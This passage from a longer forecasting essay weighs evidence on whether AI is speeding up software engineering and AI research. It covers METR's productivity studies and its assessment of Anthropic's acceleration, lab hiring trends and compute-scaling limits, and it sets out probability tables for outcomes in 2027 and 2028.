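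METR considers both results too low, partly because keen users of AI declined to take part. It had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they wanted AI for. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, used values that leaned towards high speed-ups to allow for the missing people and tasks, and still found a speed-up of only about 20%. However, data from the participants can't show how much AI helped the developers who stayed away.

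Surveys give much higher figures. Anthropic staff reported 4x in an April 2026 Slack poll of 130 people. Seven months earlier, the median among a group of heavy users was 1.25x. The two groups were different, so the rise is not a measured trend.

METR has a plausible explanation for why such answers run high. A researcher might use AI to make a chart in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand, but without AI would probably have skipped the chart and done something almost as useful. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers, between February and April 2026, about the value of their work as well as their speed. The median reported speed-up was 3x, while three questions about value gave medians between 1.4x and 2x. A similar discount would reduce the 4x at Anthropic to roughly 1.9x to 2.7x, close to the 2x that Kokotajlo assumed.

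Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

The survey also suggests slower growth than insiders expect. On one of the value questions, the median was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. Subtracting 1 from each, as in the AI Futures Project's extrapolation, gives a doubling time of seven months for the past year and 20 months for the next, compared with Kokotajlo's estimate of five months. The comparison is loose, because over a third of the respondents were academics or PhD students and few people are good at forecasting exponential growth. Still, it would be odd to trust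 the respondents' estimates for the past year and ignore their forecast for the next.

### From code to finished software

Company records avoid some of the problems with surveys. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer in June 2025 set a target of doubling engineers' output within a year. The measure of output was pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for approval. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

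By April 2026, the average active developer at the company studied submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI wrote about 90% of them. The researchers compared each developer before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, and their preferred estimate of AI's effect was 1.46x. Methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted reduced the average gain over the whole period from 42% to between 14% and 18%, and these lower estimates were not statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers argue that those methods miss gains that build up with use. They also think the company was an unusually favourable place to try AI because it paid for coding tools without limits, so they advise treating the results as an upper bound for the industry.

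The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But a pull request is only a proposed change, and users may never notice it.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched each AI user, from a sample of over 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

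| What the developer produces | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times as many |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times as many |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times as many |
| Releases | 1.3 times as many |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The study leaves out most software that companies write for themselves, and release counts don't measure whether each release now contains more. Even so, a 45-fold increase in code does not imply anything close to a 45-fold increase in useful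 software.

### A lag or a lasting bottleneck

Generalists would expect this gap to last, because they think that people limit the later stages. Demirer and colleagues measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that follows it. They estimate it at 0.25. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage of coding and one of human work that count equally, this gives

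output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × (human work)⁻³]^(−1/3)

where every quantity equals 1 before AI. If AI multiplies code by 2.8 and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, it rises by only 26%. But if AI also makes the human stage 2.8 times as productive, output rises by the full 2.8 times.

An insider can accept this equation and still call the gap a lag, because AI is already moving into the later stages. Releases rose by 10% with autocomplete and by 20% with agents that work alongside the developer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the work for each human reviewer doubled, so AI took over much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes. The gain from AI also grew with experience, from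 1.51x after three months to 1.99x after nine, but better models came out in that period and the researchers could not separate the two effects.

Generalists can reply that the company loosened its checks instead of removing the bottleneck. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Engineers undo changes in response to obvious mistakes, but code that is merely hard to maintain may cause trouble years later. Most large firms also depend on old code, and in repositories created before 2022, adopting AI raised output by only 12%, which was not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer ones.

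That last limit matters less at Anthropic, which was itself founded only in 2021. Weak demand for new apps is also weak evidence about an AI laboratory, because the laboratory uses its own research code and can benefit from improvements immediately. The bottleneck most likely to last there is specification, meaning deciding what to build and recognising whether the result is what anyone wanted, and neither study measures it. The evidence on review somewhat favours the insiders' view, but it comes from one company and covers less than a year of heavy use.

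### Whether the laboratories still hire engineers

AI companies should be among the first to stop hiring software engineers if AI can replace them, but so far they have hired more people. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, Infobae reports. In March 2026 OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 staff to about 8,000 by the end of the year, with engineering a main area of recruitment, according to Financial Express' *Amid Anthropic rivalry, OpenAI to go against layoff boom*. A job-board tracker in FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026) counted 749 open positions at OpenAI on 21 August. Several were software-engineering posts that had been open for over two years, though posts that old may just be standing invitations to apply.

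These totals include researchers and sales staff, so the number of engineers may have grown more slowly. The hiring suggests that an extra engineer still contributes something that an extra AI agent doesn't. But it is also compatible with AI being helpful. Anthropic's revenue grew far faster than its workforce, and a company may want more engineers because each one now gets more done.

Some of the new engineers do a different job from the one AI is supposed to automate. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 800 "forward-deployed" engineers in mid-November, most of whom had joined within the past year, according to a Barron's estimate in Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*. They work inside customers' firms and build AI systems for each firm's needs. Much of their work is learning how a customer operates, so demand for them could keep rising even after an Automated Coder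 arrived, and their hiring shouldn't be counted as evidence that AI can't write software.

### What an Automated Coder would look like from outside

Tool outages and holidays come fairly close to an experiment that no company will run deliberately, which is to remove its engineers or its AI coding tools and compare the losses. During an outage, managers could see how much their engineers can do without the tools, and over Christmas they could see how much agents can do while most engineers are away. If a laboratory published both results, they would be better evidence than another staff survey.

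Without such results, a useful sign for outsiders would be a laboratory that stops hiring people to write and review code while its revenue and computing power keep growing. Spending on AI is a poor substitute for this evidence. Business Standard reports that the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude overtook its monthly personnel costs in April 2026. This does not show that Claude had become more important than the staff, because the comparison values Claude at the prices customers pay, leaves out employees' pay in shares and covers much more than coding.

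The probabilities in the table are again rough judgements that assume no deliberate slowdown, and also that the necessary figures become public.

| Result | Deadline | Insiders | Generalists | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial without METR's recruitment problems finds that AI makes developers at least 3 times as fast | End of 2027 | 75% | 30% | 2.5 to 1 for insiders | Nearly 3 to 1 for generalists |
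| Developers who adopt AI tools publish at least twice as many releases | End of 2028 | 60% | 25% | About 2.5 to 1 for insiders | About 2 to 1 for generalists |
| An outside auditor confirms that Anthropic or OpenAI puts most of its new code into use without human review | End of 2028 | 65% | 25% | About 2.5 to 1 for insiders | About 2 to 1 for generalists |
| Anthropic or OpenAI employs fewer software engineers than a year earlier, while its revenue is growing | End of 2028 | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 for insiders | 1.5 to 1 for generalists |

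The threshold for the trial lies between the 11x that Kokotajlo's August numbers imply for the end of 2027 and the 1.6x on the most cautious row of the uplift table. A fall in the number of engineers would be the strongest sign of the four, but its absence would be weak evidence, because a company with an Automated Coder might keep its engineers to direct the agents. The four results would tend to occur together, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence. If none had happened by the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's August forecast of an Automated Coder in November 2027 would be very hard to defend, but Lifland's date of January 2030 could still be right.

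## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A company could automate all of its coding without its models improving any faster than before. That would seriously weaken the insider case, because insiders' main reason for expecting AGI within a few years is that AI will speed up its own development. Generalist timelines don't require this feedback, but they are compatible with a good deal of it if the speed-up stays modest or AGI depends on things that faster research can't accelerate.

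A lasting speed-up should still bring the generalists' dates forward. The superforecasters' median dates for agents that handle day-long software tasks and for AGI are about nineteen years apart. If AI research were the only thing needed in that time, and it ran at twice the speed the panel had in mind, the gap would shrink to nine and a half years and AGI would arrive in the late 2030s. A superforecaster who accepts that research has doubled in speed but still forecasts AGI in 2047 must think that the doubling won't last, or that most of the nineteen years will be spent on something other than research.

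### Faster staff and faster progress

Making a lab's employees faster speeds up AI progress by much less than it speeds up their own work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if AI were as useful to Anthropic as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast, AI would progress about 1.75 times as fast.

By October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If each doubling of staff speed multiplies progress by the same amount, Redwood's estimate implies that a real 12-fold speedup would make AI progress about 2.7 times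 as fast.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls and because individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for problems including its small sample and the framing of its questions.

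Kwa, who works at METR, tried to infer the gain from code output instead. If coding takes half the time on every project, even instant coding can at most double the number of projects, as in the earlier example, and therefore the amount of code. But Anthropic had reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer. So either the non-coding work is not a strict bottleneck, or much of the extra code contributes little.

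Kwa concludes that AI plausibly more than doubles what Anthropic's researchers can do, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. One reader objected that making code easier to produce may just let a company test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

### What METR measured inside Anthropic

METR therefore also looked at how fast the models were improving. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and measures of how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms use computing power.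 METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so Anthropic's index values aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, which meet at a break in the trend, and compares their slopes:

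acceleration = points gained per month after the break ÷ points gained per month before it

With the break in October 2025, METR's result was 1.9, meaning that Anthropic had gained about as much on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. The table lists this result with other estimates, including two from system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes with new models.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
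|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5x |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x; neither 1.3x nor 3x would surprise it |

The 95% interval shows only the statistical uncertainty within the main analysis. The alternative analyses go as low as 1.1x, which would mean Anthropic had hardly sped up. METR's judgement also covers only well-specified tasks. The index measures work that computers can check, so progress on vaguer work may have accelerated less. However, METR notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

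A single slope for the whole year also can't show whether progress jumped once or kept getting faster. Anthropic could have progressed at 1.9x all year after a single jump, or its pace could have risen steadily from 1x to nearly 3x by October 2026. Both average 1.9x, but the steady rise is much closer to what insiders predict.

Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that the trend jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise did not change. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and METR attributes the difference between its 1.9x figure and the 1.7x in the Haiku system card to newer models of this kind. The evidence against a single jump is therefore rather thin, and nobody outside Anthropic can test it.

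### One company or the whole field

METR gives two possible reasons why adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate its progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores misleading.

The first explanation fits a more ordinary account, in which Anthropic fell behind for a while and then caught up. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already proved, without any help from AI. METR lists an unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 as a reason its estimate could be too high. Catching up would also be weak evidence about the date of AGI, which depends on how fast the world's best models improve.

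But the 1.4x could also be too low. METR had inside access only to Anthropic for this assessment, so the comparison probably leaves out the newest unreleased models of Anthropic's rivals. Those models matter a good deal, since the estimate for Anthropic would also have been lower without its own unreleased models. A similar investigation at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would do more to settle the question than a more precise estimate for Anthropic.

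### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The enormous growth in Anthropic's spending can't by itself explain why its models began to improve faster. Each doubling of training compute adds roughly the same number of points on a capabilities index, so scores rise in a straight line if compute doubles at regular intervals. The line would get steeper only if compute started doubling more often, and METR is confident that faster doubling did not cause the acceleration.

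The other sources of progress must therefore have sped up by more than 1.9x. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from more compute, and that half continued at the same rate, the other half, from better algorithms and data, would have had to go 2.8 times as fast. METR's staff had thought a large overall acceleration unlikely for this reason.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Here "acceleration" means the part above the old rate, so

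speed-up due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (total acceleration − 1)

This gives 1.72x for a total of 1.9x, close to the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues calculated. It gives only 1.3x for the 1.4x from all developers' models.

The 80% is the weakest number in the assessment, because Anthropic could also have sped up by hiring more researchers, giving them more compute for experiments or finding better training methods. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Progress has also accelerated suddenly before, without much of the research being done by AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress across the industry became 90% faster in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new training method can apparently nearly double the pace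 of progress even when AI isn't speeding up its own development.

If METR is right about AI's share, however, the result should worry people who had dismissed the staff surveys. A speed-up of 1.72x is almost exactly what Redwood Research expected from staff working four times as fast at everything. The post's author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. Evidence that it was would have shortened the author's median forecast from four years to about 1.3 for an Automated Coder, and from five years to 2.5 for AI as good as people at AI research.

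So far, AI has contributed mostly as an assistant. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". The insider forecasts depend on companies running as many artificial researchers as their chips allow, but as long as every project needs a person to direct it, the number of people limits the acceleration. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

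### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. It had also refused a few of METR's requests for data. According to METR, much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

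Outsiders can therefore judge some of METR's conclusions much better than others. They can examine the published index results on the speed of progress, but they mostly have to trust METR on AI's 80% share and the absence of bottlenecks. METR itself says that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. This argument is reasonable, but it applies most strongly to the evidence that would show whether the feedback loop is real.

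Anthropic was also preparing to go public when METR published, so it had a commercial interest in appearing to progress quickly. But METR, which had seen both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, thought the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

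McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood relative to its safety policy. The analysis would be most useful if it compared similar research projects done with and without AI, because another index score could not separate AI's contribution from other factors.

Later measurements may be easier to trust. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk and that METR can publicly dispute redactions. Anthropic still chooses who evaluates it, and some experts think this threatens the evaluators' independence.

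### Who expected it

METR's team had not expected an acceleration this large, and neither had Greenblatt or Kokotajlo. Most of the METR staff on the project now believe Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, though some disagree.

People who change their minds after seeing private data are more persuasive than people who find what they predicted, but this is still one team's interpretation of one company's data.

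Mowshowitz was not surprised and made only minor changes to his views. He points out that the Opus 5.5 system card had reported an acceleration of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier, so anyone who made a large update because of METR's report had missed public evidence. That criticism is a little unfair to people who doubted a company's measurements of itself, because an outside check was worth waiting for, even one with most of the evidence missing.

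None of this would change the mind of someone who expected a doubling and expects no further speed-up. A 1.4x speed-up with AI responsible for 80% of it is about 1.3x on the table's measure, which counts only the speed-up from AI. That is the most Greenblatt had expected for 2026, so the sceptics may also have been nearly right about the industry and wrong only about Anthropic.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

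METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, introduces a paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration without any other push.

A simple calculation shows how much the timing of further progress depends on the strength of the feedback. It assumes that Anthropic moved at 2x its old rate throughout the year from October 2025 to October 2026, and so made as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old rate. That amount of progress is one step. The table shows when Anthropic would complete the next three steps if its speed stayed at 2x, rose by 1x with each step, or doubled with each step.

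| Speed after October 2026 | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2x | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2029 |
| 3x, then 4x, then 5x | June 2027 | December 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4x, then 8x, then 16x | April 2027 | July 2027 | September 2027 |

In the last row, the steps shrink so quickly that any number of them would fit before November 2027, unless a physical limit prevented it. This is consistent with Cotra's naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year. Even the first row involves feedback. If improvements keep getting harder to find, AI has to become steadily more useful just to hold progress at 2x.

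METR saw no significant limit on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Even if progress continues, it may not keep accelerating. None of the three rows requires a bottleneck to take effect within a year.

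### Readings in 2027 and 2028

The best test would be for evaluators with inside access to repeat the measurement. The table gives rough judgements of what each side should expect them to find at Anthropic when they compare the rate over the preceding twelve months with the company's rate between March 2024 and October 2025. It assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, although Amodei urged the whole industry to do so in September.

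| Speed of progress | Date | Insiders | Generalists | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5x | End of 2027 | 10% | 35% | 3.5 to 1 for generalists |
| 1.5x to 2.5x | End of 2027 | 25% | 45% | Nearly 2 to 1 for generalists |
| 2.5x to 4x | End of 2027 | 35% | 15% | Over 2 to 1 for insiders |
| Above 4x | End of 2027 | 30% | 5% | 6 to 1 for insiders |
| Below 1.5x | End of 2028 | 10% | 45% | 4.5 to 1 for generalists |
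| 1.5x to 2.5x | End of 2028 | 10% | 35% | 3.5 to 1 for generalists |
| 2.5x to 4x | End of 2028 | 20% | 15% | About even |
| Above 4x | End of 2028 | 60% | 5% | 12 to 1 for insiders |

A repeat of the 2026 result would slightly favour the generalists, even though progress would again be very fast, because the insiders' dates require progress to keep accelerating. A 3x result would support those dates in 2027 but hardly at all in 2028.

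Autonomous research could provide an earlier signal. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. If evaluators confirm by the end of 2027 that AI has made one of the most important contributions to training a new model without human direction, that should favour insiders by about three to one, on a rough judgement that this is 65% likely if insiders are right and 20% likely if generalists are. If evaluators look for such a contribution and find none, that should favour generalists by a little over two to one.

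## What larger training runs deliver

The insiders could be right even if AI never speeds up its own development much. Companies also improve their models by training them with more computing power every year, and that alone could produce AGI if it works for long enough. But companies can't keep increasing computing power this fast far beyond 2030, so someone can believe that scaling works and still expect AGI in the 2040s.

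### What "scaling still works" predicts

The claim is that every tenfold increase in effective compute brings the same gain in capability. Each increase costs ten times as much as the one before, so the third costs a hundred times as much as the first.

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms triple what a given amount of compute can achieve each year. Effective compute therefore grows about twelvefold a year. Epoch AI puts the growth in training compute slightly higher, at about fivefold. The AI Futures Project estimates that the best ECI score now rises by 15 points a year. On the twelvefold estimate, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 14 points. Larger training runs would account for roughly eight of the 15 points gained each year, and better algorithms for the other seven.

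That division is too simple, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025. In 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a company's supply of chips stopped growing, its algorithms would probably improve more slowly too.

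### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and thinking time

A company can use extra compute for pretraining, for reinforcement learning, or for inference, which means running the trained model for longer on each problem. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), compares the gains from reinforcement learning and inference using charts that OpenAI published for its early reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics contest, 100 times as much inference compute typically raised scores from about 20% to 80%. The same improvement through reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training compute. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore improved scores only about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

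Ord estimates that a 100-fold larger pretraining run, the usual step from one GPT generation to the next, improves a model as much as using 1,000 times more compute to answer each question or a million times more for reinforcement learning.

At first, companies could scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to their total training compute, because it used so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached this point in July 2025, and 80,000 Hours says that reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute. The gains Ord described, which required little extra compute, should therefore be nearly over.

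His exchange rates are rough because they depend heavily on one company's charts, some of which had no numbers on the compute axis. Better training methods could also change the rates. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which Interconnects' *How to scale RL* attributes to "Meta and friends", describes how to use small runs to predict where a large run's performance will level off. A company can then abandon a bad method before spending much on it.

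### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the clearest public test of a larger pretraining run without training in reasoning. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says many people found the model disappointing, and quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

The table compares leading models' ECI scores with the straight lines Epoch AI fitted to the best models. The line for models without reasoning (GPT-4 and GPT-4.5) rises by 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models (the rest) rises by 14. The Astra score comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

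| Model | Released | ECI | Trend line at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 135.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 149.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
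| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 |

GPT-4.5 was two points above the line for models without reasoning, so pretraining was still working. It disappointed people because o1, which OpenAI made by applying reinforcement learning to the existing GPT-4o, was already five points better.

GPT-5 then broke the pattern of each generation using more training compute than the last. Another 100-fold step would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) for pretraining, according to Transformer. OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher. Grok 4 scored two points below the trend, although its training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is still the largest Epoch AI knows of. In 2025, the size of a training run poorly predicted which model would be best.

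Large pretraining runs seem to have returned in 2026. 80,000 Hours considers a much larger run the leading explanation for the above-trend scores of Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic has not disclosed the run's size, but there are reasonable guesses about the scale of its Mythos models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, puts the later Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *My picture of the present in AI* puts Mythos at ten trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), based on how large a model Google's chips can serve.

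Halstead mentions a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that could make progress unusually fast in 2026. If companies put off larger pretraining runs while concentrating on reasoning, they could now catch up quickly, but only once. Epoch's series shows no such burst. Astra was less than a point above the line, and the best score rose at about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra.

Longer thinking alone doesn't explain Astra's high score either. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a broad index while producing about a third as much text per task. That doesn't prove Astra used less computing power, because a larger model needs more for every word.

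### What the index can't separate

The ECI shows how fast the best models are improving, but not how much of the improvement comes from compute. Some published compute figures can't be used to measure that share. For example, Epoch AI inferred the compute used to train Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores, so using that figure to test how scores depend on compute would be circular.

The gain from a tenfold increase in effective compute also seems to have changed. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and algorithms improved threefold a year in between, effective compute rose almost 90-fold for a gain of 11 points. That is about six points per tenfold increase, compared with 14 on the recent trend.

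Either compute became more productive or algorithms started improving faster. Epoch AI couldn't identify the cause, because companies increased reinforcement learning, inference compute and the use of written-out reasoning within a few months of one another. It also found no acceleration on one benchmark, WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. That is some reason to doubt that the faster trend applies to every kind of work, although Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

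### Why progress might slow around 2030

80,000 Hours argues that either AI will reach AGI by about 2030 or progress will slow markedly, because the things that drive it can't keep growing so fast. A training run in 2028 with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute might cost around $10 billion, which the largest technology companies can afford. Another 100-fold increase would require trillions of dollars and be possible only if AI revenue grew enormously.

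Chip production may be a tighter constraint than money. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. Once that share had doubled, growth would depend on how quickly TSMC could build factories. Those factories need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which from 2029 might be able to support only 20% more chip production each year. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, available compute would grow by about 50% a year, far less than the recent three- to fivefold annual growth.

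Electricity is another constraint. AI chips could use 4% of American electricity in 2028, so a further tenfold expansion would take 40%. Research labour is also limited. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and no company can grow tenfold many times without running out of good researchers.

The table applies the value of 14 points per tenfold increase to different growth rates.

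| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3x | 15 |
| 2.5x | 3x | 12 |
| 1.5x | 3x | 9 |
| 1.5x | 1.7x | 6 |

In the last two rows, progress that now takes two years would take three to five, which matches 80,000 Hours' estimate for a slowdown in compute. Progress would still be at least as fast as it was before reasoning models.

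The argument is good evidence for a slowdown, but much weaker evidence for AGI in the 2040s. If progress continued at today's pace until 2030 and then followed either of the last two rows, by 2047 there would have been about 10 to 13 years' worth of progress at today's pace. A superforecaster who relies on this argument must therefore think that AGI is still that much progress away. 80,000 Hours itself gives roughly a 40% chance that AI has transformative effects in the next few years, 30% that this happens later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else.

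### Whether the slowdown could start in 2027

Ord expects the slowdown sooner. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he predicted in February 2026 "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought companies could still increase reinforcement learning tenfold before it matched pretraining, and then perhaps tenfold again. He also expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026, which has not appeared in the ECI, but that small error is only weak evidence against his forecast for 2027.

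*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years even if AI spending stopped growing as a share of the economy. Progress would then continue, as the reply says. But if each tenfold increase kept adding as many points as it has recently, the gain would be just under nine points a year, well below today's 15, and Ord could fairly call that appreciable slowing.

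Epoch AI's chip data suggest a gentler decline. They show that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In January 2026, Epoch reported that total installed computing power was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. The total can't keep growing faster than sales forever, so unless sales growth picks up, growth in the total should fall towards 2.5-fold a year.

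Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if training runs use a larger share of the chips or last longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks this trend could end after 2027 unless companies compensate by using more chips at once.

Companies may be able to do more with their chips than raw computing power suggests. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. This should also make reinforcement learning cheaper, because much of it consists of running the model on practice tasks.

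Ord's argument about reinforcement learning is persuasive, but these figures suggest that he is more likely to be right about 2028 or 2029 than about 2027. Large companies can still scale up pretraining, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

### What the gigawatt-scale runs would have to show

A one-gigawatt data centre could hold about 900,000 H100 chips or their equivalent, judging by Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed for four months, they would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which is eight times Grok 4's total and three times the guess for Mythos 5. The extra compute alone should add between three and seven ECI points, depending on which exchange rate between compute and ECI points holds. The 90% interval for a single recent model is about six points wide, so the first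 such run may produce the expected gain without anyone being able to detect it.

A run in 2028 should be easier to judge. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 15 times its figure for 2026. That increase would add 7 to 16 points. The paper also forecasts that companies will run short of training data, which could cancel part of the gain.

The probabilities below are rough judgements that assume no deliberate slowdown. The last row also assumes that a developer publishes the comparison.

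| Result | Deadline | Insiders | Generalists | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best ECI score rises by at least 20 points in a year | End of 2027 | 45% | 15% | 3 to 1 for insiders | 1.5 to 1 for generalists |
| The best ECI score rises by less than 10 points in a year | End of 2027 | 10% | 30% | 3 to 1 for generalists | 1.3 to 1 for insiders |
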